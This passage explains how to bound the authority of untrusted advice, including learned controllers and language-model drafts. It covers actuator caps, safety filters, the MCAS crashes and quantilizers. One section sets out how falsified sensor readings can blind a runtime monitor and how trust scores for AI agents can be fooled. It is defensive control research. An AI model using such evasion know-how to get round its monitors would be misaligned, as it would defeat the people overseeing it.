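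In *Constraining Attacker Capabilities Through Actuator Saturation*, Hadizadeh Kafash, Giraldo and colleagues (2017) extend this reasoning to linear systems with several states and inputs. They allow for any attack that changes the inputs, whether by falsifying commands or sensor readings. The exact reachable set of such a system is hard to compute, so they compute an *outer ellipsoid*, a stretched sphere that contains it.

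The ellipsoid comes from a function V(x) = xᵀPx, which measures how far the state is from its target. The matrix P sets the ellipsoid's shape. The method looks for a P, and a number a between 0 and 1, such that at every step

V(next) ≤ a × V(now) + (1 − a) × (u₁²/γ₁ + … + u_m²/γ_m).

Here m is the number of inputs, and γᵢ (unrelated to the discount factor) is the cap on the *square* of input i. Each fraction is at most 1, so the last bracket is at most m. If V is at most m now, it is at most am + (1 − a)m = m at the next step. A system that starts at its target, where V is 0, therefore stays in the region where V ≤ m. For the tank with the outlet, a = 0.8 and V = (x/30)² satisfy the condition and give the same 30 cm limit as before.

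The paper's worked example has two states and two inputs, with γ set at 8 and 10. Since γ bounds the square of each input, the inputs can range over ±2.83 and ±3.16. The dangerous states are those where 0.1x₁ + x₂ is at least 3. They form a *half-space*, which is everything on one side of a straight boundary. This could represent a tank above its overflow mark. Under the original caps, the system can reach some of these states. The method looks for the loosest caps whose ellipse touches the boundary without crossing it, and finds γ = 7.54 and 5.14, or input ranges of ±2.75 and ±2.27. The first input loses 3% of its range and the second loses 28%. With another dangerous half-space on a different side, γ falls to 1.77 and 0.76, and the inputs lose 53% and 72% of their original ranges.

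An outer ellipsoid overestimates the set of states that can be reached, so caps based on it can take away more authority than safety requires. Hadizadeh Kafash and colleagues simulated 10,000 random runs and found that the ellipse approximates the states reached well. But for a single straight boundary, the exact worst case is easy to calculate by adding up the most that each input could have contributed at every past step. In their example, 0.1x₁ + x₂ can reach about 3.2 under the original caps, which is dangerous, but only about 2.6 under the new ones. Leaving the first input alone and limiting the second to ±2.78 would have been enough. Over half of the reduction in the second input's range therefore came from using the ellipsoid and was not needed for safety.

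Caps restrict the advice much more in the paper's other example, a simulated line of three vehicles travelling at 60 km/h with gaps of 1 m. Each vehicle has a controller that keeps its distance using radar or a laser sensor. A second controller adds corrections based on messages from the other vehicles, which an attacker might falsify. The second controller's output is in effect untrusted advice, and its original limits allow accelerations of about 1 m/s². The method reduces these limits to between 0.17 and 0.22 m/s². In the simulation, an attack makes two vehicles collide under the original limits but not under the new ones.

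With the lower limits, the vehicles take longer to reach the desired speed. A correction of 0.17 m/s² needs 16 seconds to change a vehicle's speed by 10 km/h, while one of 1.1 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds. The guarantee also doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies the distance-keeping controllers' readings, because the calculation treats those controllers as a fixed part of the dynamics. The paper's claim that no attack on sensors or actuators can cause a crash is therefore too broad.

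### Pushing back against a bad input

The calculations so far show how far advice can push a system when no trusted input opposes it, but sometimes one can. After the Nauka module docked with the International Space Station, a software failure fired the module's thrusters, and the station lost control of its orientation for 45 minutes. Other thrusters fired against Nauka's until the module ran out of fuel.

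Bouvier and Ornik (2022), in *Resilience of Linear Systems to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, study failures in which some actuators (the devices that act on a system, such as valves and thrusters) produce outputs that the controller didn't choose, anywhere in their full range. A valve that follows untrusted advice also fits this description well. A system is *resilient* to such a *loss of control authority* if the remaining actuators can still bring it to every target state, whatever the lost ones do.

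To check for resilience, the designer subtracts the worst that the lost actuators can do from what the others can do. The tank's pump can move the level by 10 cm a minute. It must hold 6 cm a minute in reserve to cancel the valve, which leaves 4 cm a minute in either direction. Because the level stays constant when nothing flows, any remainder above zero is enough to reach every target eventually. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2022) gives the general version, which requires that the trusted controls be stronger than all the undesirable inputs combined and that the system not diverge on its own.

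A resilient system may be of little use if it takes too long to reach its target. *Quantitative Resilience of Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier, Xu and Ornik, 2021) measures the delay by comparing two shortest times to reach each target, one with every actuator under control and one with the lost actuators producing whatever inputs delay the system most. *Quantitative resilience* is the smallest ratio of the first time to the second over all targets. A value of 1 means the loss causes no delay, and a value near 0 means the system may hardly move.

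Suppose the tank is 20 cm off target. If the valve helps the pump, the level moves 16 cm a minute and the return takes 20/16 = 1.25 minutes. If the valve opposes the pump, the level moves 4 cm a minute and the return takes 5 minutes. The ratio of the two times is 1.25/5 = 0.25, whatever the starting distance. With a cap of c cm a minute on the valve, the ratio is (10 − c)/(10 + c).

| Cap on the valve (cm a minute) | Return from 20 cm, valve helping | Return from 20 cm, valve opposing | Quantitative resilience |
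|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.67 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0.67 |
| 6 | 1.25 minutes | 5 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.05 minutes | 20 minutes | 0.05 |
| 10 | 1 minute | Never | 0 |

When the valve is as strong as the pump, the pump must run at full power just to hold the level steady. It can't bring the level back, and any rain moves it further away. A valve slightly weaker than the pump is nearly as bad, as the return time at a cap of 9 shows. If rain adds 3 cm a minute while the pump is lowering the level against the valve, the level falls by only 1 cm a minute, and the return takes 20 minutes instead of 5.

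Someone deciding whether to connect the valve to a model might prefer to compare both times with the 2 minutes the pump needs on its own from 20 cm. With a valve cap of 6, good advice saves 45 seconds and the worst advice adds 3 minutes. Quantitative resilience combines this gain and loss into a single number, so it doesn't show the size of either.

Bouvier and Ornik find that most systems are not resilient in the strict sense because they have some tendency to move by themselves. If an outlet shrinks any deviation from the tank's resting level by a fifth each minute, the pump's spare 4 cm a minute can hold the level at most 20 cm from rest, so the pump cannot reach targets further away. It can still always return the level to rest, which may be all the owner wants. If deviations grew by a fifth each minute instead, the pump could return the level to rest only from within 20 cm. Without the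 valve it could do so from within 50 cm, so connecting the valve would shrink the recoverable set by more than half.

These results assume that the controller observes the bad input. Bouvier and Ornik put sensors on every actuator, so the pump's controller could measure what the valve is doing at each moment and cancel it exactly. A controller that measures only the water level, once a minute, can bring the level to within 6 cm of the target and keep it there, but it can't guarantee anything closer because the valve may do anything during the next minute. This is probably good enough for a tank with a margin of 12 cm.

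A false reading can be worse than no reading. If the valve's sensor reports that it is draining 6 cm a minute when it is filling at that rate, the pump adds 6 cm to compensate and the level rises 12 cm in a minute. Advice that passes through software is easier to observe than a misfiring thruster, since the designer can record every command. But the record shows only the model's commands, and a sticking valve may move differently.

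Redundancy is also necessary. *Designing Resilient Linear Driftless Systems* (Bouvier and Ornik, 2020) proves that a system can't survive the loss of an arbitrary actuator unless it has more actuators than states. The tank meets this condition, with two actuators and one state, but to survive the loss of either actuator, each would have to be stronger than the other, which is impossible. It is resilient only to the loss of the valve, which is acceptable if nothing untrusted can control the pump.

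Resilience guarantees only that the water eventually returns to its target. If the pump starts three minutes late, the valve may already have moved the level 18 cm, past a mark at 12 cm.

### Steps, rates of change and running totals

If advice may move the level by at most L in one step, n steps in the same direction can move it by n × L. Checking each step separately won't reveal this, because every step is within its limit. The designer can also limit how much the input changes from one step to the next, or cap the total distance that all steps together can move the state.

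The table compares these limits on the valve, with the pump idle and the valve starting at 0.

| Limit on the valve | Furthest after 1 minute | After 10 minutes | After an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 cm in any minute | 6 cm | 60 cm | 360 cm |
| The same, and the setting changes by at most 1 cm a minute each minute | 1 cm | 45 cm | 345 cm |
| 6 cm in any minute, and 12 cm in total | 6 cm | 12 cm | 12 cm |
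| 0.2 cm in any minute | 0.2 cm | 2 cm | 12 cm |

A limit on the rate of change helps mainly at the beginning, when it gives an operator time to notice a change. Over an hour, it removes only 15 cm of the possible movement. It can also do harm when the advice needs to stop, because closing the valve from +6 in steps of 1 adds another 15 cm of water. The trusted fallback should therefore be able to close the valve immediately, even if the advice can't.

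A limit on the running total lets the valve react quickly while bounding the total change over the hour. To get the same bound from a cap on each minute, the designer would have to limit the valve to 0.2 cm a minute, which makes it almost useless in a storm. However, a valve that has used up its 12 cm can't drain any more, even when the advice to keep draining is correct, and the pump then has to remove the remaining water. The designer must also decide when to reset the count. If it resets every hour, for example, the valve can move the level by 12 cm every hour, which is the same as a cap on each step with a longer step.

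How the total is counted also matters. In their 2020 paper, Bouvier and Ornik limit the total *energy* of an input, which is the sum of its squared values over time. This suits some physical inputs but protects the tank poorly. With a limit of 144, the valve could run at 6 for 4 minutes and move the level by 24 cm, at 3 for 16 minutes and move it by 48 cm, or at 1 for 144 minutes and move it by 144 cm. Because squaring gives small values little weight, the limit allows the most movement when advice is slightly wrong for a long time. Limiting the total centimetres of movement instead avoids this problem.

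Attackers may have reasons to prefer small steps. In *Enforcing Safety under Actuator Attacks through Input Filtering*, Escudero, Murguia and colleagues (2021) distinguish attacks that stay within a system's normal behaviour from those that don't try to hide. Hidden attacks cause smaller but persistent damage, while open ones can cause more damage quickly but tend not to last, because operators respond. A designer who looks only for large deviations in the state would miss hidden attacks.

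Escudero and colleagues also object that a fixed cap can be too restrictive for the controller to do its job, because the cap applies at all times. They replace it with a filter that remembers past commands, so it can treat brief and sustained commands differently. The designer chooses how much the filter may alter the original commands, and a computer then searches for a filter that keeps the system safe within that limit.

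Their method assumes a system that settles by itself, but a simple filter for the tank illustrates the idea. The filter keeps a number s, which starts at 0. Each minute it sends the valve the advice minus s, limited to the valve's range of −6 to +6, and then adds half of what it sent to s. If the advice is +6 every minute, the valve gets 6, 3, 1.5 and so on, and the total never exceeds 12 cm. A single +6 goes through in full. For any sequence of advice between −6 and +6, s stays in that same range, so the net total, which is twice s, stays within 12 cm either way. This filter tracks only past commands, and one that also checks the water level could allow more.

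### MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX

MCAS, a flight-control function on the Boeing 737 MAX, shows how a limit on each step can fail when nothing limits the total of all the steps. MCAS followed a fixed rule and was not a learned system, but the rule acted on a sensor reading that could be wrong, and the pilots could override the result. Its authority therefore raises much the same questions as that of untrusted advice.

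*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (US National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) describes how MCAS worked. It operated when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If a sensor indicated that the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS would move the stabilizer again 5 seconds later if the sensor reading was still high.

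Boeing raised the limit on each MCAS movement from 0.6 degrees to 2.5 during development, according to *MAX’s Return Delayed by FAA Reevaluation of 737 Safety Procedures*, a press account of the Indonesian investigators' final report. The new limit was much higher than the original safety assessment had specified, and Boeing did not update the assessment in time for the US aviation regulator to review the change. AirInsight quotes the investigators' conclusion that the limit increased as Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds.

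The stabilizer's full range is 17.1 degrees, according to KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the final report from Indonesia's transport safety committee. One movement of 2.5 degrees is about 15% of that range. But when the stabilizer is level with the aircraft's centre line, it can move only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction. Two movements of 2.5 degrees would use up that travel if nobody reversed them, whereas it would take seven movements of 0.6 degrees.

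On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After the flaps came up, the stabilizer automatically pushed the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots reversed the movement, and another began about 5 seconds after they finished. They kept the flaps extended for almost two minutes, then retracted them, and over the next six minutes the stabilizer received more than 20 further automatic nose-down commands. The pilots countered each one, but only partly for the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

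Twenty full movements would add up to 50 degrees, nearly three times the stabilizer's range. The stabilizer stayed far from that total because the pilots kept reversing the movements, so the net movement depended on the pilots. If a pilot reverses only 2 of every 2.5 degrees, 0.5 degrees remain each time, and after five rounds the stabilizer is as far out of position as it would be after one full movement that nobody countered.

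Boeing relied on this human correction in its safety analysis, assuming that pilots would readily recognize an unintended movement and act immediately to remove the extra force on the controls. On that basis, it classified unintended MCAS operation as "major", which ranks below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". The NTSB found that the pilots' responses on the accident flights did not match these assumptions. The false sensor reading also set off a stall warning and made the airspeed and altitude displays disagree, so the pilots had several apparent problems at once. Boeing's simulator tests had reproduced the stabilizer's movement without these alerts.

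AirlineRatings reports that Indonesian investigators found Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a simulator or look at repeated activations. Boeing, however, told the NTSB that its simulator assessments had included movement to the maximum authority, and that pilots had reassessed the hazards after the 2016 design change. Under either account, Boeing may have underestimated the effect of repeated activations, because testing one movement to its limit doesn't show what happens after twenty.

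A limit on MCAS's total movement of the stabilizer would have made repeated activations much less dangerous, provided that the pilots' corrections didn't reset it. MCAS in effect started a new count each time the pilots used their switches, so each correction gave it another opportunity to move the stabilizer. A limit of 2.5 degrees in total for as long as the sensor reading stayed high would have prevented this. The pilots would still have faced the false reading and the other alerts, so this limit alone might not have saved the flight.

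The pilots also had two cutout switches that could disconnect the stabilizer's electric motor and reduce MCAS's authority to zero. On the aircraft's previous flight, with the same sensor error, a different crew noticed the repeated movements and used the switches. When the captain switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, so he disconnected the motor again and the crew finished the flight by turning the stabilizer by hand.

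The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches as well, in March 2019, but by then the stabilizer was out of position. Disconnecting the motor prevented further automatic movements but did not undo the earlier ones, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the control column to stay level. The flight recorder shows movements about half a minute before the crash that are consistent with the motor being reconnected. Another automatic movement followed, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

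## Letting advice through only while recovery is possible

The crew of flight 302 apparently used the cutout switches too late. A safety filter is meant to act while recovery is still possible, so it accepts an advised action only if the next state will be in the recoverable set under every allowed disturbance. Otherwise it applies the trusted fallback. Unlike a fixed cap, this rule can permit a large input when the state is well inside the recoverable set and almost none near the edge.

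Suppose that rain and demand can change the tank's level by up to 3 cm a minute, and that the marks are 12 cm above and below the target. The pump can bring the water back from any level between the marks, so all those levels are recoverable. When the level is 3 cm above target, the filter accepts advice of +6, because even with rain the water reaches only the upper mark. At 8 cm it accepts at most +1. At 11 cm it rejects even advice to leave the valve closed, because rain alone could make the tank overflow, and starts the pump.

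### Why the adviser doesn't matter

Let R be the recoverable set, and let π(x) be the fallback's action in state x. The filter accepts advice a if the next state f(x, a, w) lies in R for every allowed disturbance w, and otherwise uses π(x). By induction, if the system starts in R, it stays there.

Suppose the state at time t is in R. If the filter accepts the advice, the next state is also in R, because the filter checks this before accepting. If it rejects the advice, the fallback acts. The fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely from any state in R, so it can still do so from the next state, which is therefore also in R. The state stays in R in both cases, and every state in R is safe, so the system never becomes unsafe.

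The only fact about the advice that the proof uses is that it passed the check, so the adviser's accuracy, motives and record don't matter. The proof also assumes that the system starts in R, that f and the allowed disturbances cover what can really happen, and that the filter has access to the true state x.

### A car and an obstacle

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a stationary obstacle. The fallback is to brake at 5 m/s², and the filter decides every 0.1 s. The car needs v²/(2 × 5) metres to stop from speed v, or 40 m at 20 m/s, so the state is recoverable if the gap is at least 40 m.

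A learned planner advises accelerating at 2 m/s². In 0.1 s the car would cover 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s, and from that speed it needs 20.2²/10 = 40.80 m to stop. The filter therefore accepts the advice only if the gap is at least 2.01 + 40.80, or about 42.8 m. At 42.5 m it rejects the advice, and the car brakes and stops 2.5 m short of the obstacle.

Now suppose the road is wet and the car can brake at only 4 m/s². The filter still calculates with 5, so it again starts braking at 42.5 m. The speed at the obstacle is given by

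v² = 20² − 2 × 4 × 42.5 = 60,

so the car hits it at about 7.7 m/s. The proof is still valid, but it describes a car with better brakes. A filter designed for 4 m/s² would accept the advice only with a gap of at least 53 m, which would prevent this crash but also make the car brake about 10 m earlier than necessary on a dry road.

### Four ways to run the test

*Simplex* is the oldest of the common designs. Nesti and colleagues note that engineers first used it to try out new controllers on safety-critical systems. A monitor checks whether the system is about to leave the region from which a simple controller can recover it. If it is, the monitor gives that controller full control. In the car, the simple controller replaces the advice to accelerate at 2 m/s² with full braking at 5 m/s².

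A *control barrier function* allows smaller corrections. It is a function h of the state that is zero or positive when the state is recoverable and negative otherwise. For the car, h can be the distance that would remain after an emergency stop, d − v²/10, where d is the gap. The filter requires

h(x(t+1)) ≥ (1 − r) × h(x(t)), with r between 0 and 1.

If h starts at zero or above, this inequality keeps it there. The number r is the largest share of the remaining margin that the system may use up in one step. The filter then looks for the action u closest to the advice a:

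minimise (u − a)², subject to h(f(x, u, w)) ≥ (1 − r) × h(x) for every allowed w, with u within the actuator's range.

At 20 m/s and a gap of 42.5 m, h is 2.5 m. The table shows how the choice of r changes the result.

| Share of margin r | Gap below which the filter limits advice of +2 m/s² | Acceleration allowed at 42.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.8 m | +1.2 m/s² |
| 0.5 | 45.6 m | −1.9 m/s² |
| 0.1 | 68.1 m | −4.4 m/s² |

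With r = 1, the car may keep accelerating at 1.2 m/s² for another 0.1 s, although Simplex would already be braking hard. This uses up the whole margin, so the car must brake at full force from the next step on. With r = 0.1, the filter starts correcting much earlier, but more gradually. Full braking leaves h unchanged, so at least one action always satisfies the inequality.

*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) notes that finding a valid barrier function for a nonlinear system with limited inputs is still an open problem. The optimisation that enforces the barrier constraint is easy when the input enters the dynamics in a simple way, but otherwise it may not finish in time. It can also have no solution when limits conflict. Near the boundary of the safe region, small fluctuations may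 switch the constraint on and off repeatedly, which makes the control jerky and wears out the actuators.

A *predictive safety filter* checks at each step whether recovery is possible, so it doesn't need the whole recoverable set in advance. It searches for a plan that starts as close as possible to the advised action, respects every limit and ends in a state known to be safe, such as a standstill. It carries out the first action and saves the rest. If the next search fails, the system can follow the saved plan to safety. For the car at 42.5 m, the filter would find a plan to accelerate at 1.2 m/s² and then brake fully for about 4 s. It might also find a plan that no fixed fallback includes, such as steering into an empty lane. But it has to search about 40 steps ahead every 0.1 s.

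A *shield* suits a system that has a limited number of states and whose rules can be written in logic. Suppose the tank's safe levels fall into four bands, numbered 1 to 4, with band 0 meaning dry and band 5 meaning overflow. Each minute, the valve can raise the level by one band, lower it by one band or stay closed, and the weather can raise or lower it by up to one band. The valve must also stay closed for a minute between filling and draining.

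Before the tank goes into service, the designer removes every state from which no action is certain to be safe. Band 4 straight after filling is one of these, because the valve can't drain yet and another band of rain would make the tank overflow. The shield must therefore forbid filling in band 2, since filling and rain together would lead to that state. The designer repeats this until there are no more states to remove. The shield then allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of the remaining states.

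| Method | Prepared in advance | Test at each step | If the advice fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplex | Region from which the fallback recovers | Is the predicted state in the region? | The fallback takes over |
| Barrier function | The function h | Would h fall too fast? | The closest action that passes |
| Predictive filter | A small set of safe end states | Does a safe plan start with this action? | First step of the closest safe plan |
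| Shield | Allowed actions for every state | Is the action allowed? | Another allowed action |

All four methods leave advice unchanged if it passes the test, unlike a fixed trust weight. Simplex and the shield do nearly all the difficult work before the system starts, so they suit slow processors. The barrier function and the predictive filter usually stay closer to the advice, but they depend on a calculation finishing on time.

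### Accepting several steps at once

A trusted controller can be much slower than the learned system it supervises. Power companies, for example, must decide which generators to run in each period, and an exact solver may take a long time to make each decision. In *Certified Speculative Execution for Untrusted AI Agents*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) let an untrusted source draft several steps in advance and call the solver only when the draft isn't good enough.

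A trusted checker simulates the draft and stops at the first step that breaks a constraint. The system then looks for the longest safe opening part of the draft that also passes a cost test:

cost of these steps + estimated cost afterwards ≤ estimated cost now × (1 + τ)

where τ is the tolerance. Suppose the estimated cost of the rest of the day is €100 and τ is 0.04. Three drafted steps cost €30 and leave an estimated €72, which makes €102 and passes. Four steps cost €40 and leave €66, which makes €106 and fails. The system carries out three steps and then asks for a new draft. If not even one step passes, the solver chooses the next action.

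Zhou and colleagues tested this on a simulated household battery with drafts from six language models, none of which they trained for the task. When the system carried out the drafts directly, one model with 12 billion parameters broke a constraint in 98% of episodes, and a smaller one did so in every episode. With the checker in place, no model broke any constraints. They also wrote an adversary that knew every detail of the system and tried to break as many constraints as possible. It broke a constraint in every episode when acting directly. With the checker it broke none, but the solver had to make every decision, so the system no longer saved any time.

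Safety checks alone let through some very expensive drafts. The next table shows average results on the battery over 100 episodes, with drafts based on a forecast.

| What the system checks | Solver calls avoided | Extra cost compared with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Safety only | 100% | 44.5% |
| Safety and estimated cost | 60% | 0.6% |
| Same, with a margin for error in the estimate | 37% | 0.02% |

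On the generator problem, where one solver call took almost 28 seconds, drafts from a model with 8 billion parameters made episodes 2.96 times as fast on average, but the total time for all 50 episodes fell by only about half. A simple rule that leaves the same generators running gave a total speedup of 1.79. This comparison favours the model, because its tolerance was 0.15 and the rule's was 0.04. When the model also used 0.04, its total speedup was 1.85. With the looser tolerance, the model's drafts added 2.1% to the cost on average and 15.5% in the worst episode.

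The safety proof assumes that the solver can find a permitted action in every state the system reaches. This is a strong assumption because a sequence of permitted steps can lead to a state with no permitted next step. Suppose a house will need 8 kW in the next hour and can draw at most 5 kW from the grid. A draft that empties the battery this hour breaks no limit yet, but it leaves the solver no way to supply the other 3 kW in the next hour. To prevent this, the checker must test whether each step is allowed and whether the resulting state is recoverable. The tests found no violations, so the problem apparently didn't arise in these simulations.

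### Simplex on a real robot

Jäger and colleagues tested one filter first in the model used for its proof and then on hardware, which gives unusually clear evidence of how much a wrong model matters. Their wheeled robot, built for tasks such as delivering parcels, must stay within 1 m of a planned path. The fallback is a simple path-following controller, in one or two versions. For each version, they calculated in advance the position and heading errors from which it can return to the path without exceeding the 1 m limit.

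Every 0.05 s, the monitor predicts where the proposed action will take the robot. If no version of the fallback could recover from there, the fallback takes over. The fallback returns control only once the robot is well inside the region where the fallback is stable, which helps prevent rapid switching.

In the first simulation, which used the same equations as the proof, the researchers reversed the main controller's steering for 3 seconds in each of 4,000 runs. Checking a single predicted step was enough to keep the robot within 0.98 m of the path. In a more realistic simulation with wheel slip and sensor noise, the same check let the robot stray by up to 3.3 m.

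The researchers then injected faults while the real robot drove along circular paths. The table combines their results for three fallback arrangements and three curvatures.

| How far ahead the monitor predicts | Fallback interventions | Violations of the 1 m limit | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 48 | 27 | 11.4 m |
| 0.25 s | 58 | 36 | 2.3 m |
| 0.5 s | 129 | 3 | 1.1 m |
| 0.75 s | 70 | 0 | 0.7 m |

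A longer prediction makes the monitor act earlier, which leaves room for effects that the model omits. But the researchers chose the length by trial and error, so it is a safety margin rather than part of the proof. There were no violations in 70 interventions, which is encouraging, but if the interventions were independent, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4%.

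All three violations at 0.5 s occurred when the monitor could use both versions of the fallback. In the first simulation, access to both versions had let the main controller stray further on average before the fallback took over. A larger recoverable set lets more advice through but leaves less room for errors in the model.

Finally, the researchers let a neural network trained to imitate a human driver drive the robot on an outdoor course, with a prediction horizon of 0.6 s. In three runs, the largest deviation was 0.41 m, and the fallback intervened about once per run. On the circular paths, each decision took 0.03 ms on average and 4.1 ms at worst, well within the 50 ms available.

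### Limits of the recoverable set

A filter can also fail by being too cautious. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) studies a car whose learned perception system may miss obstacles. A separate program detects obstacles using only the geometry of laser measurements, and it stops the car if the learned system has missed one. The guarantee covers stationary obstacles that are tall enough for their distance, provided the car stays below a certain speed and its sensors work.

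In simulation, the car hit an undetected obstacle in its own lane in all 10 runs when the learned system drove alone, while the filter stopped the car every time. When the obstacle was in a neighbouring lane and posed no danger, the filter still often braked because it couldn't tell the lanes apart, and the car completed its route in only 1 of 10 runs. When Bansal and colleagues let the filter use the learned system's lane markings, the car completed its route in 7 of 10 runs, still without collisions.

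This improvement makes the filter depend partly on the system it supervises. Bansal and colleagues prove that the original guarantee still holds if lane detection is independent of obstacle detection and only obstacle detection fails. But in their test, both outputs came from one learned model using the same sensors, so a single fault could plausibly affect both. They describe the added risk when both fail as marginal, but it depends on how errors spread. Suppose a lane error alone causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle would cause one 90% of the time without a filter, and a lane error misleads the filter half the time. When both faults occur, their formulas give a 10% chance of an accident if the filter ignores the lane markings and about 50% if it uses them.

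A safer way to reduce unnecessary stops is to tell the learned system why its action failed and let it try again. The second proposal must pass the same test, so the proof still holds. Bansal and colleagues tried this with a different planner, which could account for the obstacle's location, and the car completed its route in 29 of 39 runs.

For larger systems, the recoverable set may be impossible to calculate. If a designer divides each variable into 100 values, the car's speed and gap give 10,000 combinations, and six variables give a trillion. Jäger and colleagues' calculation used only two error variables and the path's curvature, yet it took a laptop about 100 minutes for each version of the fallback. Designers can instead use a simple shape that fits inside the true set, but the filter then intervenes more often than necessary.

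When it is hard to write equations that cover the dangerous situations, Nesti and colleagues suggest using a *safety envelope* instead, as they did for their rover. The envelope can limit speed, position and distance from obstacles. It is much easier to build, but a state inside it isn't necessarily recoverable. A designer would still have to show that the rover can stop from every permitted combination of speed and distance.

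Filters also protect only against harms that their state variables describe. If the tank's state is just its water level, a filter will accept advice to fill the tank from a polluted main, because the level stays between the marks. Adding a variable for water quality would help if someone thinks of it and the plant can measure it. To catch harms that build up slowly, such as wear on a valve that reverses every minute, the state has to include a record of past actions.

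### When the measurements are false

If a check would block a dangerous action, an attacker may be able to get the action through by falsifying the readings that the check uses. Al-Eryani (2026), in *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, works out when a filter can withstand this. In the mobile network studied, a learned controller shifts traffic between cells, and a monitor switches to a fallback if a cell approaches overload. Some of the monitor's readings come from customers' phones, which an attacker can own cheaply, and others come from counters inside the base stations.

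Suppose an attacker can choose the values of up to q readings, and a monitor doesn't intervene on the learned controller until the state leaves a chosen *trigger set*. Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, such a monitor can guarantee safety if and only if the system is *2q-sparse observable*, meaning that the history of readings still determines the state after any 2q sources of readings are removed.

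A tank with four gauges, two of which may be false, shows why the number is 2q rather than q. The true level is 13 cm above target, past the mark, but the attacker makes two gauges show 5. The readings are then 5, 5, 13 and 13. They would be the same if the level were 5 and the attacker had made the other two gauges show 13, so no calculation can tell the two cases apart. With a fifth gauge, three correct readings would outnumber two false ones.

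A monitor can still avoid the overflow by using the fallback whenever any level consistent with the readings is dangerous. Al-Eryani proves that this cautious monitor stays safe whatever the attacker does to the q readings under attack, provided the true state is among those the monitor considers. Below the 2q threshold, however, the monitor no longer controls when the learned controller may run, because the attacker can force the fallback at will by showing 13 on two gauges when the true level is 5.

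The simulated network had six cells in a ring, with six readings from phones and two from trusted counters. It could tolerate one false reading. With two false readings, a monitor that accepted the attacker's preferred estimate never switched to the fallback, and the load in the simplified model rose to 53 times the limit. The cautious monitor switched at step 13, with the load at no more than 58% of the limit. An ordinary monitor that fits all the readings by least squares also switched in time, at step 14. The attack shows that a monitor can fail completely, but it is weak evidence of how vulnerable the monitors in current use are.

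To succeed, an attacker would also need false readings that closely match the network's dynamics. With a 1% error in the attacker's model, the attack became detectable in 92% of trials. The learned controller must also have enough authority to push the network into the hidden dangerous state, which it couldn't do when it could act on only one or two of the six cells. Limiting what advice can do may therefore protect a monitor whose readings are poor.

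The most effective defence in the simulation was a third trusted counter. Two counters didn't determine the state of the whole network, so the monitor had to rely partly on the phones. With a third, the monitor could ignore the phones, so it wouldn't be misled even if all six phone readings were false. Defining safety by total load alone also helped. The original network could then tolerate three false readings instead of one, because the monitor no longer had to work out the load in each cell. These numbers depend on the layout of one small simulated network, and Al-Eryani claims only that the mechanisms are general.

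The calculated tolerance can be too high when the model is estimated from real data. When Al-Eryani estimated the network's dynamics from a sample of its output, an error of about 0.1% in the model raised the calculated tolerance from one false reading to three, although the true tolerance hadn't changed. The error made some hidden states look barely visible, when any real measurement noise would have masked them. Al-Eryani therefore recommends counting a state as visible only if it affects the readings by more than a stated minimum.

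An attacker can also cause trouble without falsifying any readings, by using many phones to create real traffic. The monitor then measures the actual load and switches to the fallback correctly, but the fallback may be too weak. In one simulation, the fallback kept the network safe against 2 extra sessions per period but failed at 5. Better measurements wouldn't have helped, because the disturbance was larger than the fallback could handle.

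Some proposals for supervising groups of AI agents use no physical measurements. They give each agent a trust score based on how well its messages match what the other agents expect. Al-Eryani proves that a monitor that reads only messages and compares them with models of the agents cannot tolerate any false readings. If an attacker falsifies the data that the agents read, honest agents will report the same false picture, and the monitor will treat their agreement as a sign of reliability.

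In a simulation with five agents, each agent correctly reported what it had seen, and no trust score fell below 0.48, even as the network passed its safe limit and reached 35 times that level. The same scoring method worked well against an ordinary fault, cutting one agent's score from 1.00 to 0.02 when its report was wrong. One such scheme's designers advise connecting at least one agent in each control loop to hardware counters. Al-Eryani agrees, but if every other reading may be false, the counters alone must determine the safety-relevant state, and two counters weren't enough on the six-cell ring.

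## Limits measured against a trusted policy

A safety filter needs a description of the states it must avoid, but nobody can write one that covers every harmful reply to a customer or every harmful change to a company's software. The people who already write these replies and make these changes may very rarely cause harm. Their way of working can serve as a *trusted policy*, a rule for choosing actions, possibly with some randomness, whose risks people already accept. A designer can then limit how far a new system departs from this policy without listing the harms.

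### Choosing among the trusted policy's better actions

Jessica Taylor proposed the *quantilizer* for this purpose in a 2016 paper. Suppose a firm's experienced staff answer complaints, and an untrusted model scores possible replies. The highest-scoring reply might be one that no employee would send. A quantilizer ranks the replies the staff might write, keeps the best fraction q by score, and picks one of those at random. With q = 0.01, it could draw 1,000 replies of the kind the staff write, keep the ten highest-scoring ones, and send one of the ten at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, which is probably safe even if nobody can tell which one is rotten.

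Let D(a) be the probability that the trusted policy takes action a, and Q(a) the probability that the quantilizer does. Actions below the cutoff have Q(a) = 0. The actions that remain have a total probability of q under the trusted policy, so the quantilizer divides each one's probability by q to make them add up to 1. If several actions tie at the cutoff, the definition in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) gives them the leftover probability in proportion to D. In every case Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q. If h(a) is the harm from action a, and harm is never negative, then

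expected harm = sum of Q(a) × h(a) ≤ sum of D(a) × h(a) / q = (1/q) × the trusted policy's expected harm.

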